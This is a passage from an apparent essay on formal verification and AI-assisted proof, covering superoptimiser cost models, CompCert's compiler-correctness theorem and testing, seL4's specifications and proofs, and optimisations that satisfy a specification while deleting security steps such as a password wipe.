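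Work in 2026 has moved towards whole projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench as one of its main tests. In this benchmark, a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase, using definitions and lemmas that other people wrote for their own purposes.

Mathematics better shows how far proof search has come. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI, Claude, to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Sutherland ran an independently written checker on the whole 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes.

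Five days after the original proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was released, a version appeared that was more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed the shorter version. This is a case of optimisation against a fixed specification, because the statement stayed the same and the quantity being minimised was the length of the proof, which anyone can count.

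After this proof, proof search probably won't remain the main obstacle to verifying ordinary programs, most of which need long proofs but few new ideas. The proof is weaker evidence for premise 3 itself, because although the Riemann hypothesis concerns only mathematics, Claude learned from human writing on all subjects and Alpöge guided it. CryptOpt's random search is better evidence that a lack of knowledge about the world is no handicap, although its problem was much easier.

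### Faster on which machine, and for whom?

A program's running time depends on its input and the machine it runs on. The program's owner usually wants to minimise the average running time over the inputs and machines it is used with in practice. Neither those inputs nor those machines appear in the specification.

Kuepper and colleagues timed code on real processors because they considered models of hardware inaccurate. The fastest code on one processor was not always the fastest on another. They also found it surprisingly hard to time code accurately, and too much noise could keep the search from making progress. They therefore ran the old and new programs many times in random order and compared the median times. Code sometimes ran faster when it had been optimised on a different processor from the one it was meant for, apparently because the other processor's timings were steadier.

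Workloads matter just as much. Chakarov and colleagues got only a rough idea of their engine's speed from artificial data. The services differed in the rules and requests they sent, and in the engine's running conditions, such as how busy the processor was and when Java paused to clear unused memory. Using real traffic, the team found cases where the new engine was slower than it could be, optimised them and proved the new code correct.

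Sorting shows why a proof cannot replace this kind of information. Insertion sort and merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, both satisfy S₂, the specification that requires an ascending permutation. On a list of 1,000 different numbers, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons if the list is already ascending and 499,500 if it is descending. Merge sort makes about 5,000 in either case. If every list is in one of these two orders and a fraction r are descending, insertion sort makes 999 + 498,501r comparisons on average, which is less than 5,000 only if r is below about 0.8%. The value of r, and therefore which program is better, depends on where the lists come from.

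### A formal cost model

A formal cost model calculates a program's cost from its text, which replaces timing the program as it runs. Denali, a 2002 superoptimiser that Kuepper and colleagues describe, used such a model of the Alpha EV6 processor. It used a solver to try to refute statements such as "no program can compute this function in at most 8 cycles". A refutation yields a program that meets the limit. By raising and lowering the limit, Denali could find the fastest program according to the model. Rules fixed the moves, the states and the test of success, so the task was a closed domain.

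How much speed the owner loses depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose that the model's estimate of every program's running time is within a fraction δ of the truth, and that the search finds the program with the lowest estimate. If t is the true time of the fastest program, its estimate is at most (1 + δ)t. The chosen program's estimate is no higher, so its true time is at most

t × (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

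If the cost model is accurate to within 10% (δ = 0.1), the chosen program is at most 22% slower than the best one, which is often good enough. But OpenSSL's hand-written code was only 1.3% faster than CryptOpt's, and guaranteeing a choice within 1.3% of the best would require a model accurate to about 0.65%. A bad cost model can make the program slower, but it can't make its answers wrong unless the specification sets a time limit. It can also leave a timing leak unnoticed.

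In the sorting example, the cost model was fully formal, since it only counted comparisons, but the choice of algorithm still depended on the workload through r. Minimising the worst case over all inputs removes r, and merge sort then wins easily, with at most about 9,000 comparisons against 499,500. But an owner whose lists nearly always arrive in ascending order would get a program that makes five times as many comparisons as necessary on almost every list. The owner can instead add a fixed list of expected inputs to the cost model. This makes the optimiser's task closed again, but somebody has to collect the examples, and they go out of date when users change their habits.

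In a few cases, the rule for scoring code also sets the cost people care about. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, charges for each instruction according to a published schedule, so a superoptimiser can calculate a program's fee units exactly. But Ethereum's developers can revise the schedule, and which parts of a program run most often still depends on its users.

Premise 3 therefore holds more firmly for finding a correct program than for finding the fastest one. But optimising for speed can require very few facts about the world. At each step CryptOpt measures only which of two programs runs faster, and it could not use that result to predict anything about the people whose messages the code encrypts. Amazon's engineers had much more information because they could study real requests. An AI doing their job would need those requests or a summary of them, and how much it learned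 about customers from a summary would depend on what the summary contained.

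## What does the CompCert proof guarantee?

Superoptimisers improve one piece of code at a time, but a compiler has to translate any program it is given from a language people can write into instructions a processor can run. CompCert compiles almost all of the C language and comes with a machine-checked proof that its translations are faithful. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria first released it in 2008, and it now produces code for four families of processor.

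Among large verified systems, CompCert is probably the nearest to a closed domain. A compiled program should do what its source program does. The behavior of both depends only on the meanings of C and the processor's assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions, so nobody has to ask what the users of a particular program want from it.

### The theorem

As before, Beh(p) is the set of behaviours that a program p can show. For CompCert, a behaviour is a record of every input and output during a run, plus whether the program ended normally, ran forever or "went wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something to which C gives no meaning (undefined behaviour), such as dividing an integer by zero or reading past the end of an array.

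Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states a theorem that amounts to the following. For every source program p and compiled program q, if CompCert turns p into q without reporting an error, and no behaviour in Beh(p) goes wrong, then

Beh(q) ⊆ Beh(p).

The source program thus acts as the specification of the compiled one. If someone has proved that p satisfies a specification S that excludes going wrong, then Beh(q) ⊆ Beh(p) ⊆ S, so the compiled program satisfies S too. This holds for every program and every such specification, so the compiler needs only one proof.

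The theorem guarantees inclusion rather than equality because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If the function f prints "a" and g prints "b", C allows the expression f() + g() to print either "ab" or "ba". The compiler may produce a program that always prints "ab".

The condition about going wrong also allows the compiler to make more optimisations. Suppose p divides by zero but never uses the result. A good compiler deletes the unused division, so q ends normally, which p could not do. Without the condition, this harmless optimisation would make the theorem false. With it, the theorem does not cover source programs with undefined behaviour, so anyone who relies on the theorem must first establish that the source has none.

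CompCert may also stop with an error message. CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the example of a function with more than four gigabytes of local variables. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless, much like the program that "sorts" every list by returning the empty one. Only testing and use can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

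Like the sorting specification S₂, the theorem sets no limit on running time. It also sets no limit on memory use. According to CompCert's manual, the code CompCert produces generally runs about twice as fast as unoptimised code from the compiler GCC, and about 10% slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation.

### Fifteen small translations

CompCert compiles C to assembly in 15 passes through eight intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof. Suppose one pass turns p into q and the next turns q into r. If nothing in Beh(p) goes wrong, then nothing in Beh(q) does, because Beh(q) ⊆ Beh(p). The theorem for the second pass therefore applies to q, and Beh(r) ⊆ Beh(q) ⊆ Beh(p). Repeating this argument covers all 15 passes. The final theorem is only about C and assembly, so a badly defined intermediate language might make the proof harder to find but could not change the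 theorem's meaning.

To prove a single pass correct, Leroy defines which states of the original and translated programs correspond. The proof then shows that corresponding states step to corresponding states, with the same inputs and outputs. By induction, the whole runs match. This shows that the compiled program can do whatever the source program does, but the theorem needs the converse. The converse follows because the assembly program is deterministic, so with the same inputs its only behaviour is the one already matched.

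By 2009 the development had taken 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. The compilation algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%. By 2011 the development had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*, 2011). AI is now good at writing proofs, which make up most of this text. Axon, a more recent verified compiler, was built in Lean with the AI coding agent Claude Code (*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, 2026).

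### Searching without proof, checking with proof

Some passes depend on a search that would be hard to verify directly. For example, the early passes can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage in which it calculates. Two variables cannot share a register if the program still needs both values. The compiler builds a graph with a node for each variable and an edge for each such conflict. It must then assign registers so that no edge joins two nodes with the same register, a problem known as graph colouring.

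Suppose variable a conflicts with b, and b conflicts with c, but a and c are never needed at the same time. Then two registers are enough, one for a and c and one for b. With thousands of variables, a good assignment is hard to find, but checking one still takes only one comparison for each pair of conflicting variables.

Leroy therefore left the search to ordinary, unverified code and proved the checker correct. If the checker finds a conflict, compilation stops. This method is called translation validation. A validator V is verified if there is a proof that, for all p and q,

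V(p, q) = true implies that q preserves the behaviour of p.

An unverified pass followed by a verified validator gives the same guarantee as a verified pass. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, adds that if validation fails for an optimisation pass whose input and output are in the same language, the compiler can continue with the pass's input instead of stopping. CryptOpt, the random optimiser for cryptographic code, also pairs an unverified optimiser with a verified validator.

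### Testing with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program had to have exactly one meaning, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and any dependence on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler. Every program ended by printing a checksum, a number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the majority, that compiler was probably at fault.

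Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 teams of compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Twenty-three of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off.

CompCert had bugs too. One test function checked whether −1 was less than or equal to an expression whose value is always 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but the code CompCert generated gave false because CompCert failed to treat the comparison as one between signed numbers. This error and five like it were in the front end, the part that reads the C text, which the proof did not cover at the time. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions between number types.

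Two more bugs came from the specification. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field is too small for that number. The formal model of the processor had no such limit, so the proof succeeded. CompCert's *Module Asm*, the file containing the model, explicitly leaves these limits to the assembler, the program that turns assembly text into machine code. The assembler rejected the instruction, so nobody could have run the faulty program.

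Most optimisation takes place in a compiler's middle stages, where Yang and colleagues found bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. After the fixes, they tested the version of CompCert then under development for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. It was the only compiler for which this was true. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the tests did not cover all of C.

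John Regehr, one of the study's authors, later tested CompCert again because it had gained new features, including function inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of its body. His blog post *Trust, But Verify* reports that a million random programs revealed no errors in CompCert 2.0 and one in GCC. Another million, with heavy inlining in CompCert 2.1, revealed none in CompCert, GCC or the compiler Clang. But Regehr had switched off optimisation in GCC and Clang, and expected that they would have miscompiled a few programs in a million with it on. CompCert was as reliable as GCC and Clang were without optimisation, and produced faster code.

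If a compiler miscompiled three programs in a million, a test of a million programs would miss the fault about 5% of the time. Tests like Regehr's can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about three in a million, and only for programs like those Csmith generates. The proof covers all programs, but it does not cover the unverified parts of CompCert, where the tests found most of its wrong-code bugs. In a reply to the post, Leroy said that Csmith had also found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows this, but users would not want it.

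### What has to be right without proof

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything the guarantee depends on. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but they thought it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit one. The guarantee also depends on Coq correctly translating the verified compiler into the language OCaml, and on an OCaml compiler correctly turning the result into a program that runs.

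Calls to unverified OCaml code, such as the register allocator, carry a subtler risk. Coq treats the external code as a mathematical function, which always returns the same result for the same input. A real OCaml function might keep a counter and return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second. Coq would then accept a proof that the two results are equal, although they differ when the program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no CompCert bug that arose this way or from the translation into OCaml.

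The errors they did find were more mundane, and none was in the verified parts. Three of them show where the trouble lies:

- A test program had a global array t with three entries and a local array t with four, and asked for a new array as long as t. By the rules of C, this means the local one, but CompCert used the global one. The fault was in an unverified part, the step that prepares the C text for the verified passes. The later passes then faithfully translated the wrong program.
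- Another unverified step expands a command to copy a block of memory into actual instructions. On four types of processor, it tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same, and CompCert silently produced wrong code.
- Some commands overwrite registers that the formal model listed as untouched. Here the specification was wrong. The compiled programs were apparently still right, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. But somebody could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct, and obtained wrong code.

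The release notes for CompCert 3.5 (2019) list two similar mistakes in the models of PowerPC and x86 processors. The compiled code was correct, but the developers had proved it correct "against the wrong specification".

The theorem also depends on assumptions about the environment a program runs in. For example, CompCert's model assumes that a request for more memory always succeeds. In theory, an optimisation that has been proved correct could therefore delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did. They concluded that the most useful next step would be to test the models of assembly language, and the conventions by which compiled programs exchange data, against real machines.

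### Changes since 2022

The proof still does not cover the first and last steps of compilation. According to the current manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified, and the unverified parts include preparing the source text, assembling and linking. NewReleases' *CompCert 3.17*, a copy of the release notes from February 2026, lists corrections to how CompCert prepares "switch" statements and to calculations it performs while compiling.

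The developers also extend the proof to cover more of the compiler's work. Version 3.10, released in November 2021, did this for bit fields, which pack several small numbers into one unit of memory. More recently, Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, dealt with memory copying, which caused the silent error on four types of processor. They work on software that protects nuclear reactors. Control engineers draw diagrams of connected blocks, a generator turns the diagrams into C, a separate program compares the C with the diagrams, and CompCert compiles the C.

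CompCert was slow at handling the many small data copies in the generated C. In a separate version of the compiler, Berard and Kreckel merged neighbouring copies and added a proved pass that breaks each copy into simple steps. This made the trusted base smaller, because the part that remains unverified is a much simpler translation of each step into an instruction. The functions that bring in the input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, or 1.90 times once the generator also put its variables in a better order. The new passes are not yet part of the company's production tools.

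Regulators have begun to take the proof into account. According to CompCert's project page, the compiler qualified in March 2026 for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and for the first time the makers of critical flight software could count the use of a compiler towards certification.

### What the compiler does not need to know

Leroy's long 2009 paper describes an application that must print a prime number. If the source program printed 7 and the compiled program printed 11, the result would still meet the application's specification, but it would violate CompCert's theorem. A compiler that used the specification could use this freedom to optimise, but each change to the specification might then require a new proof. CompCert gives up this freedom and requires the compiled program to print 7, the number the programmer chose, so its proof does not depend on the program's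 purpose.

This strongly supports premise 3 of the closed-domain argument, that finding the program and its proof requires no facts about the world. For example, Csmith's random programs have no purpose, but a compiler still translates them either correctly or incorrectly. CompCert compiles them by the same rules it uses for a reactor's protection software.

Premise 4, that any program passing the check is acceptable, holds only if the source program was acceptable. If a booking site ignores cleaning fees when it ranks rooms by price, a correct compiler preserves the mistake. Berard and Kreckel expect engineers to keep testing the whole protection system, however good the compiler is. Even if the source program is acceptable, the compiled program may be too slow, or an optimisation may leak a secret through its running time.

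The specification also contains some facts about the world, but they concern machines rather than people, such as which registers a command overwrites. These facts have to come from manuals and experiments, and the errors in the processor models show that getting them right is not easy. However, the facts are the same for every program. Without a verified compiler, developers of safety-critical software sometimes turn optimisation off and review the assembly code by hand, and they have to repeat the review for each new program. The work of specifying CompCert benefits every program that anyone compiles with it, whereas the owner of a booking site has to justify the work of specifying it by the benefit to that site alone.

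## What does the seL4 proof guarantee, and what did its specification take?

CompCert's developers took most of their specification from the C standard and processor manuals. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, could learn from earlier systems, but no document specified what seL4 should do, so they had to work out the specification along with the program.

The core of an operating system, or kernel, is the software that runs with the processor's full privileges. It divides memory and processor time among the other programs and controls how they communicate. Nothing can protect the rest of the computer from the kernel, so a single bug in it can do unlimited damage. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers moved everything they could, including device drivers, into ordinary programs outside it. This left a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code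 (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*).

A program running on seL4 can act on an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The designers had to decide, for example, what happens when two programs hold capabilities for the same object and one deletes its own. In seL4, the object survives until the last capability for it is gone. A different kernel could follow a different rule, and no manual or theorem establishes which is right. seL4's rule later turned out to let information leak.

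### From a Haskell prototype to machine code

The team wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and connected it to a simulated processor so that real programs could run on it. A tool then translated the prototype into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. The result was the *executable specification*, which describes how the kernel works, including its data structures. Other members of the team wrote an *abstract specification* by hand. It describes only what each operation does. The team then rewrote the prototype in C, because Haskell programs need supporting software that is much bigger than seL4. Since the proof is about the C code, nobody has to trust the translation into Isabelle or the rewrite in C.

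*seL4*, a shorter 2010 article by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, illustrates the three levels with the scheduler, which decides which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification requires it to pick a ready thread of the highest priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns. The C code implements this with linked lists and pointers. If thread A has priority 5, thread B has priority 3 and both are ready, the abstract specification permits A, B or idling, while the executable specification permits only A.

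A scheduler that always idled would therefore satisfy the abstract specification, even though no program would ever run. It is the same kind of weakness as in the first sorting specification, which accepted a program that always returns the empty list. seL4 doesn't have this problem, because the team also proved that the C code follows the executable specification. Write A, E and C for the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code. The two theorems together say that

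Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(E) ⊆ Beh(A).

Each inclusion is a refinement, meaning that the more detailed description does nothing the less detailed one forbids. The team proved each refinement by matching states and steps, as Leroy did for CompCert's passes, but here every step of the more detailed description must have a match in the less detailed one. For example, when the executable specification runs thread A, the matching abstract step is choosing A. In the proof, user programs can make any change to anything they have access to between kernel calls, so the result also holds for malicious programs.

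About 80% of the effort on the first refinement went into invariants rather than matching the steps. Invariants are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every call. For example, if an entry in a doubly linked list points forward to a second entry, the second must point back to the first. The team had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves all of the more than 150 invariants.

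If its assumptions hold, the proof shows that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and finishes every call. These guarantees follow from functional correctness, so nobody had to list every kind of crash.

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later tool, similar to CompCert's translation validation, that automatically compares the compiled machine code with the C code. The tool took about two person-years to build and apply. It found small differences between how the compiler and the proof interpreted C, but no real compiler bugs in seL4's machine code. Users of the processors it supports no longer have to trust the compiler, though the whole chain isn't a single theorem in Isabelle because the tool relies on SMT solvers.

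### How much work went into the specification?

The abstract specification has 4,900 lines and took about four person-months to write. The Haskell prototype has 5,700 lines and took about two person-years, and the translator into Isabelle took another three months to set up. Writing the C code took two months. The proofs took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into general tools and libraries, eight into the first refinement and three into the second. The proof, including its libraries, has 200,000 lines.

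These figures allow a rough test of the strong form of the critics' reply, that specification takes at least as much effort (f) as ordinary programming (c), or f ≥ c. Four months is too low for f, because most of the design decisions were made in the prototype. Adding the prototype and the translator gives about 2.6 person-years. For c, a standard formula based on the length of the code gives four person-years, and a German team that built a comparable kernel called Pistachio spent about six. On this estimate, f is between 43% and 65% of c, so much of the difficulty moved into the specification, but not all of it.

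Both numbers leave something out. The four to six years would buy a conventionally tested kernel, which is much less trustworthy than seL4. Klein and colleagues put seL4's total cost at $362 per line of code, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a certificate that demands less. On the other side, 2.6 years doesn't include the corrections that the specifications needed once the proof had begun. There were a lot of them:

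| Reason for the change | Changes to the specifications | Changes to the C code |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found by testing and early use | – | 16 |
| Faults found by the proofs | about 250 | 144 |
| To make the proofs easier | about 294 | 54 |
| To show users the limits of the code | 34 | – |
| Total | about 578 | 214 |

Almost three quarters of the changes were to the specifications. Counting only faults, the share was about 250 of 410, or 61%, although a single design mistake may have required changes to both specifications and so been counted twice. Brooks's remark that much of the work of building a program is debugging the specification fits seL4 well.

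But most of this debugging didn't require knowledge of the world. Typical faults in the specifications were a missing check on what a program passes to the kernel, a side effect that broke an invariant halfway through an operation, and an assumption that was too strong. The team found them when proofs failed, without asking users or studying attackers. Specification work can therefore be difficult and still be closed. A machine could detect that two descriptions disagree, and often identify which one breaks an invariant, but people would be needed when the disagreement showed that they hadn't decided what they wanted.

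The faults in the C code were simpler. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places someone had forgotten to update. The interrupt controller on Arm processors, for instance, returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. The code checked for this value almost everywhere, but in one place it checked for zero. None of the 160 faults was a flawed algorithm, because the programmers had worked from a detailed design that had already passed the first proof. Many of the faults could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in, and testing and early use had caught only a tenth of them.

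A refinement proof can't reveal a mistake that the specification and the code share. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answered that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in Isabelle, that its concepts are easier to reason about, and that whole classes of bugs are gone. Somebody still has to check the specification, but this is a good reason to prefer that to checking the code.

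### When the specification changes

Regenerating a program from a specification takes little effort only while the specification stays the same. The seL4 team once added a system call that combined several existing ones. It took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Another addition was the *reply capability*, which lets the receiver of a message answer once and then disappears. Adding it changed less than 5% of the code, but proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this.

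Optimisations that did not change the kernel's visible behaviour were much easier. The largest was a fast route for sending short messages, the operation that matters most for a microkernel's speed. An unverified version took 224 processor cycles per message. The proof exposed a few rare cases it handled wrongly, and fixing them raised the count to 259. Further tuning brought the verified version down to 227. Verifying this route took five person-months and hardly affected the proofs about the design. An invariant the team had already proved let them shorten another optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

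AI may make these repeated proofs much less work. In 2026, a system that combined a language model with Isabelle's automatic tools proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 proofs. But the benchmark supplied the theorem statements, and finding the right invariants to state was a large part of the original work.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The abstract specification defines what every call does, but it is hard to tell from its 4,900 lines whether one program could tamper with another. Later proofs therefore added two requirements closer to what people want from a kernel. *Integrity* means no program can change data without permission, and *confidentiality* means no program can learn data without permission.

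Both theorems start from a policy that the system's builder supplies. The policy is a graph in which each node is a group of programs and the arrows show what each group may do to the others, such as read their memory or send them messages. Under the integrity theorem, a call made on behalf of a group can change only what that group's arrows allow. Under the companion theorem, the group can never gain more authority than the policy gives it. The two proofs took only 7.4 person-months because the team could prove the theorems for the abstract specification, and refinement then extended them to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving them directly for the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

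seL4 enforces whatever policy it is given, provided the policy meets some general conditions. If the builder of a car lets the entertainment system write to the memory of the brake controller, the theorems still hold and the car is still dangerous. Knowing which programs to keep apart is a matter of knowing about cars.

Confidentiality is harder to state, because comparing the states before and after a step doesn't show what a program has learned. One has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a theorem of this kind for partitions, which are groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart. Write s ~ₚ t if the states s and t look the same to partition p. Suppose that s and t look the same to the scheduler, to p, and to every partition that may send information to p, directly or through others. Then for every number of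 steps n,

s′ ~ₚ t′,

where s′ and t′ are any states that the kernel can reach from s and t in n steps. For example, let the policy allow partition 1 to send information to partition 2 but not the reverse. If someone changes a password stored in partition 2 and runs the system again, partition 1 must end up in exactly the same state as before.

The 2009 kernel would have failed this test. In *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012) reported a confidentiality proof for about 98% of seL4 and explained that the rest, scheduling and interrupt handling, could not pass without changes. The team added a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed-length turn in a fixed order, so no partition can influence when another runs. Apart from one small edit to simplify the proof, the new scheduler was the only change to the C code.

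The other leaks remain possible in general, and the theorem excludes them through conditions on how a system is set up:

- Only the timer may interrupt the processor. Drivers have to keep asking their devices whether anything has happened.
- Devices may not write to memory on their own.
- Nobody may remove a communication channel between partitions once the system is running.

The last condition concerns the deletion rule. An object disappears when its last capability is deleted, so the effect of deleting a capability in one partition depends on whether another partition still has one, and this can reveal information. Whoever sets up the system must therefore put a spare copy of each capability that crosses between partitions where no program can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last one.

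The specification had to change more than the code. Where it left a choice open, a kernel could base the choice on a secret, so the team had to specify every such choice that programs could observe. Klein and colleagues count 18.5 person-months for this and for repairing the older proofs, almost as much as the 20.4 person-months for the confidentiality proof.

seL4 had thus been functionally correct for years while its specification permitted several ways to leak information. Murray and colleagues write that some of them surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for a long time. This was a world-specification gap, since users of a secure kernel want secrets kept and the 2009 specification didn't require it. To close it, the team had to write down a second requirement, which meant thinking about what an attacker might observe, and only then could the proof assistant show where the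 kernel fell short.

The theorem covers information that passes through memory, registers and the kernel's own data, but it largely leaves out timing. If two partitions share a cache, a small fast memory inside the processor, one may be able to infer from its own delays what the other has been doing. A partition can also delay the start of the next turn by making a system call just before its own turn ends. Builders can clear the cache between turns or forbid late calls, but both measures slow the system down. Sison's September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, shows that work on proving protection against timing leaks is still under way.

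### What the proofs assume and cover today

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the organisation that now looks after the kernel, lists what has to be right without proof:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- **Hardware.** The processor has to behave as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
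- **Caches and address translation.** The kernel has to manage the processor's caches, including the one that stores recent translations of memory addresses, and the proof assumes that it does this correctly.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines run before the proof begins to apply.
- **The kernel's own view of memory.** The team proved conditions under which the kernel's memory behaves normally, but Isabelle doesn't check that the list of conditions is complete.
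- **Devices with direct access to memory.** They must be absent or well behaved, so their drivers need proofs of their own.
- **Side channels.** The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the model of the hardware, and the Foundation says openly that others exist.

The guarantees also depend on the processor and the chosen options. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 isn't necessarily verified, and that a verified kernel doesn't isolate anything if the system on top of it is set up wrongly. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent announcements in its *seL4 News*.

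| Version of seL4 | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes, on one board | yes, on one board |
| Arm, 32-bit, able to host other operating systems | yes | no | no |
| Arm, 64-bit | yes | yes, since 2026 | no |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | sources differ |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, with new real-time scheduling | yes, since 2026 | no | no |
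| Intel and AMD, 64-bit | yes, without the fast message route | no | no |
| Several processor cores at once | no | no | no |

*The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, lists the machine-code proof for RISC-V as finished, but the seL4 Foundation's list of configurations doesn't. The proofs have grown to nearly a million lines. Extending them to similar hardware has become much easier. The share of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13% to 90% in a year, according to the Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025).

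### Faults since 2009

In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case in which the verified code departs from its specification, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. The Foundation has an interest in saying so, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, and outsiders have had reason to look for such a case and publish it. People have found faults in versions without proofs, such as the multicore versions. In the verified versions, they have found small faults in every kind of code or assumption the proofs don't cover, including boot code and assumptions about hardware and compilers.

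This record concerns how well the implementation matches the specification. It doesn't show that the specification is what users want, and the developers still test verified code, partly to find out whether the kernel's interface does what they intended.

Version 17.0.0 of seL4, released in the second half of 2026 after an audit, fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in the unproved parts of verified versions. Some of these problems were relevant to security. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them, but didn't say whether an AI model had found them. It said the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. An attacker targeting a system built on seL4 has good reason to start with those parts, or with the policy that the system's builder chose.

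## What may a proved program do that its specification does not mention?

For years, seL4 satisfied a specification that left several ways for information to leak. Its programmers had no reason to look for them. An optimiser searches through everything a specification permits, because that is how it finds faster programs. Its task is to

minimise cost(q), subject to Beh(q) ⊆ S.

If q satisfies S, and deleting one step of q gives a faster program that also satisfies S, then q is not the fastest program that satisfies S. The fastest one therefore contains no step that takes time and that S doesn't require. A programmer may have had a good reason for such a step, such as protecting a password, but under this definition of the task the step is waste.

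A weak search often misses these savings. Suppose that one in a million of the programs that satisfy S takes some dangerous shortcut, and that the shortcut makes a program faster than all the others. A search that picks n programs at random and keeps the fastest will end with the shortcut with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

The chance that the search picks a program with the shortcut is about 0.1% for a thousand programs, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. If the shortcut saved no time, the chance would stay at one in a million however long the search ran. So stronger search is dangerous mainly where protections slow the program down, as many do without changing its answer.

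Chlipala's *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* compares the problem to making a wish to a genie, who may deliver something terrible that fits the wish's literal wording. The examples below don't depend on anything like a genie, and ordinary compilers already produce some of them.

### A deleted password wipe

D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe a C function that does four things:

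1. It reads a password into an array of 64 characters.
2. It computes a hash of the password, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original.
3. It overwrites the array with zeros.
4. It returns the hash.

Nothing reads the array after step 3, so any later write to it is useless, and compilers delete such writes. Researchers have proved this optimisation correct by several methods, and the compiler GCC applies it by default when optimisation is on. The compiled function returns the same hash a little sooner, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through a bug elsewhere in the program.

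D'Silva and colleagues use the term "correctness-security gap" for cases where a compiler optimisation preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in the source code. They explain that this can happen even when the compiler has no bugs, because correctness proofs model the state of the program but not the state of the machine. In the usual model of C, for example, a function's local variables cease to exist when it returns, but in a real computer their bytes remain until something overwrites them.

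CompCert's theorem has the same limit. As Monniaux (2023) explains in *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler*, CompCert preserves externally observable events and treats the contents of registers and memory as internal. The inclusion Beh(q) ⊆ Beh(p) therefore holds with or without the wipe.

Moving code can have a similar effect. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0 and then, if it has special privileges, to a secret value. A compiler that optimizes on the assumption that the program usually has these privileges may store the secret first and replace it with 0 if the program lacks them. The variable ends with the right value, but the secret was briefly in memory in a setting the programmer considered unsafe.

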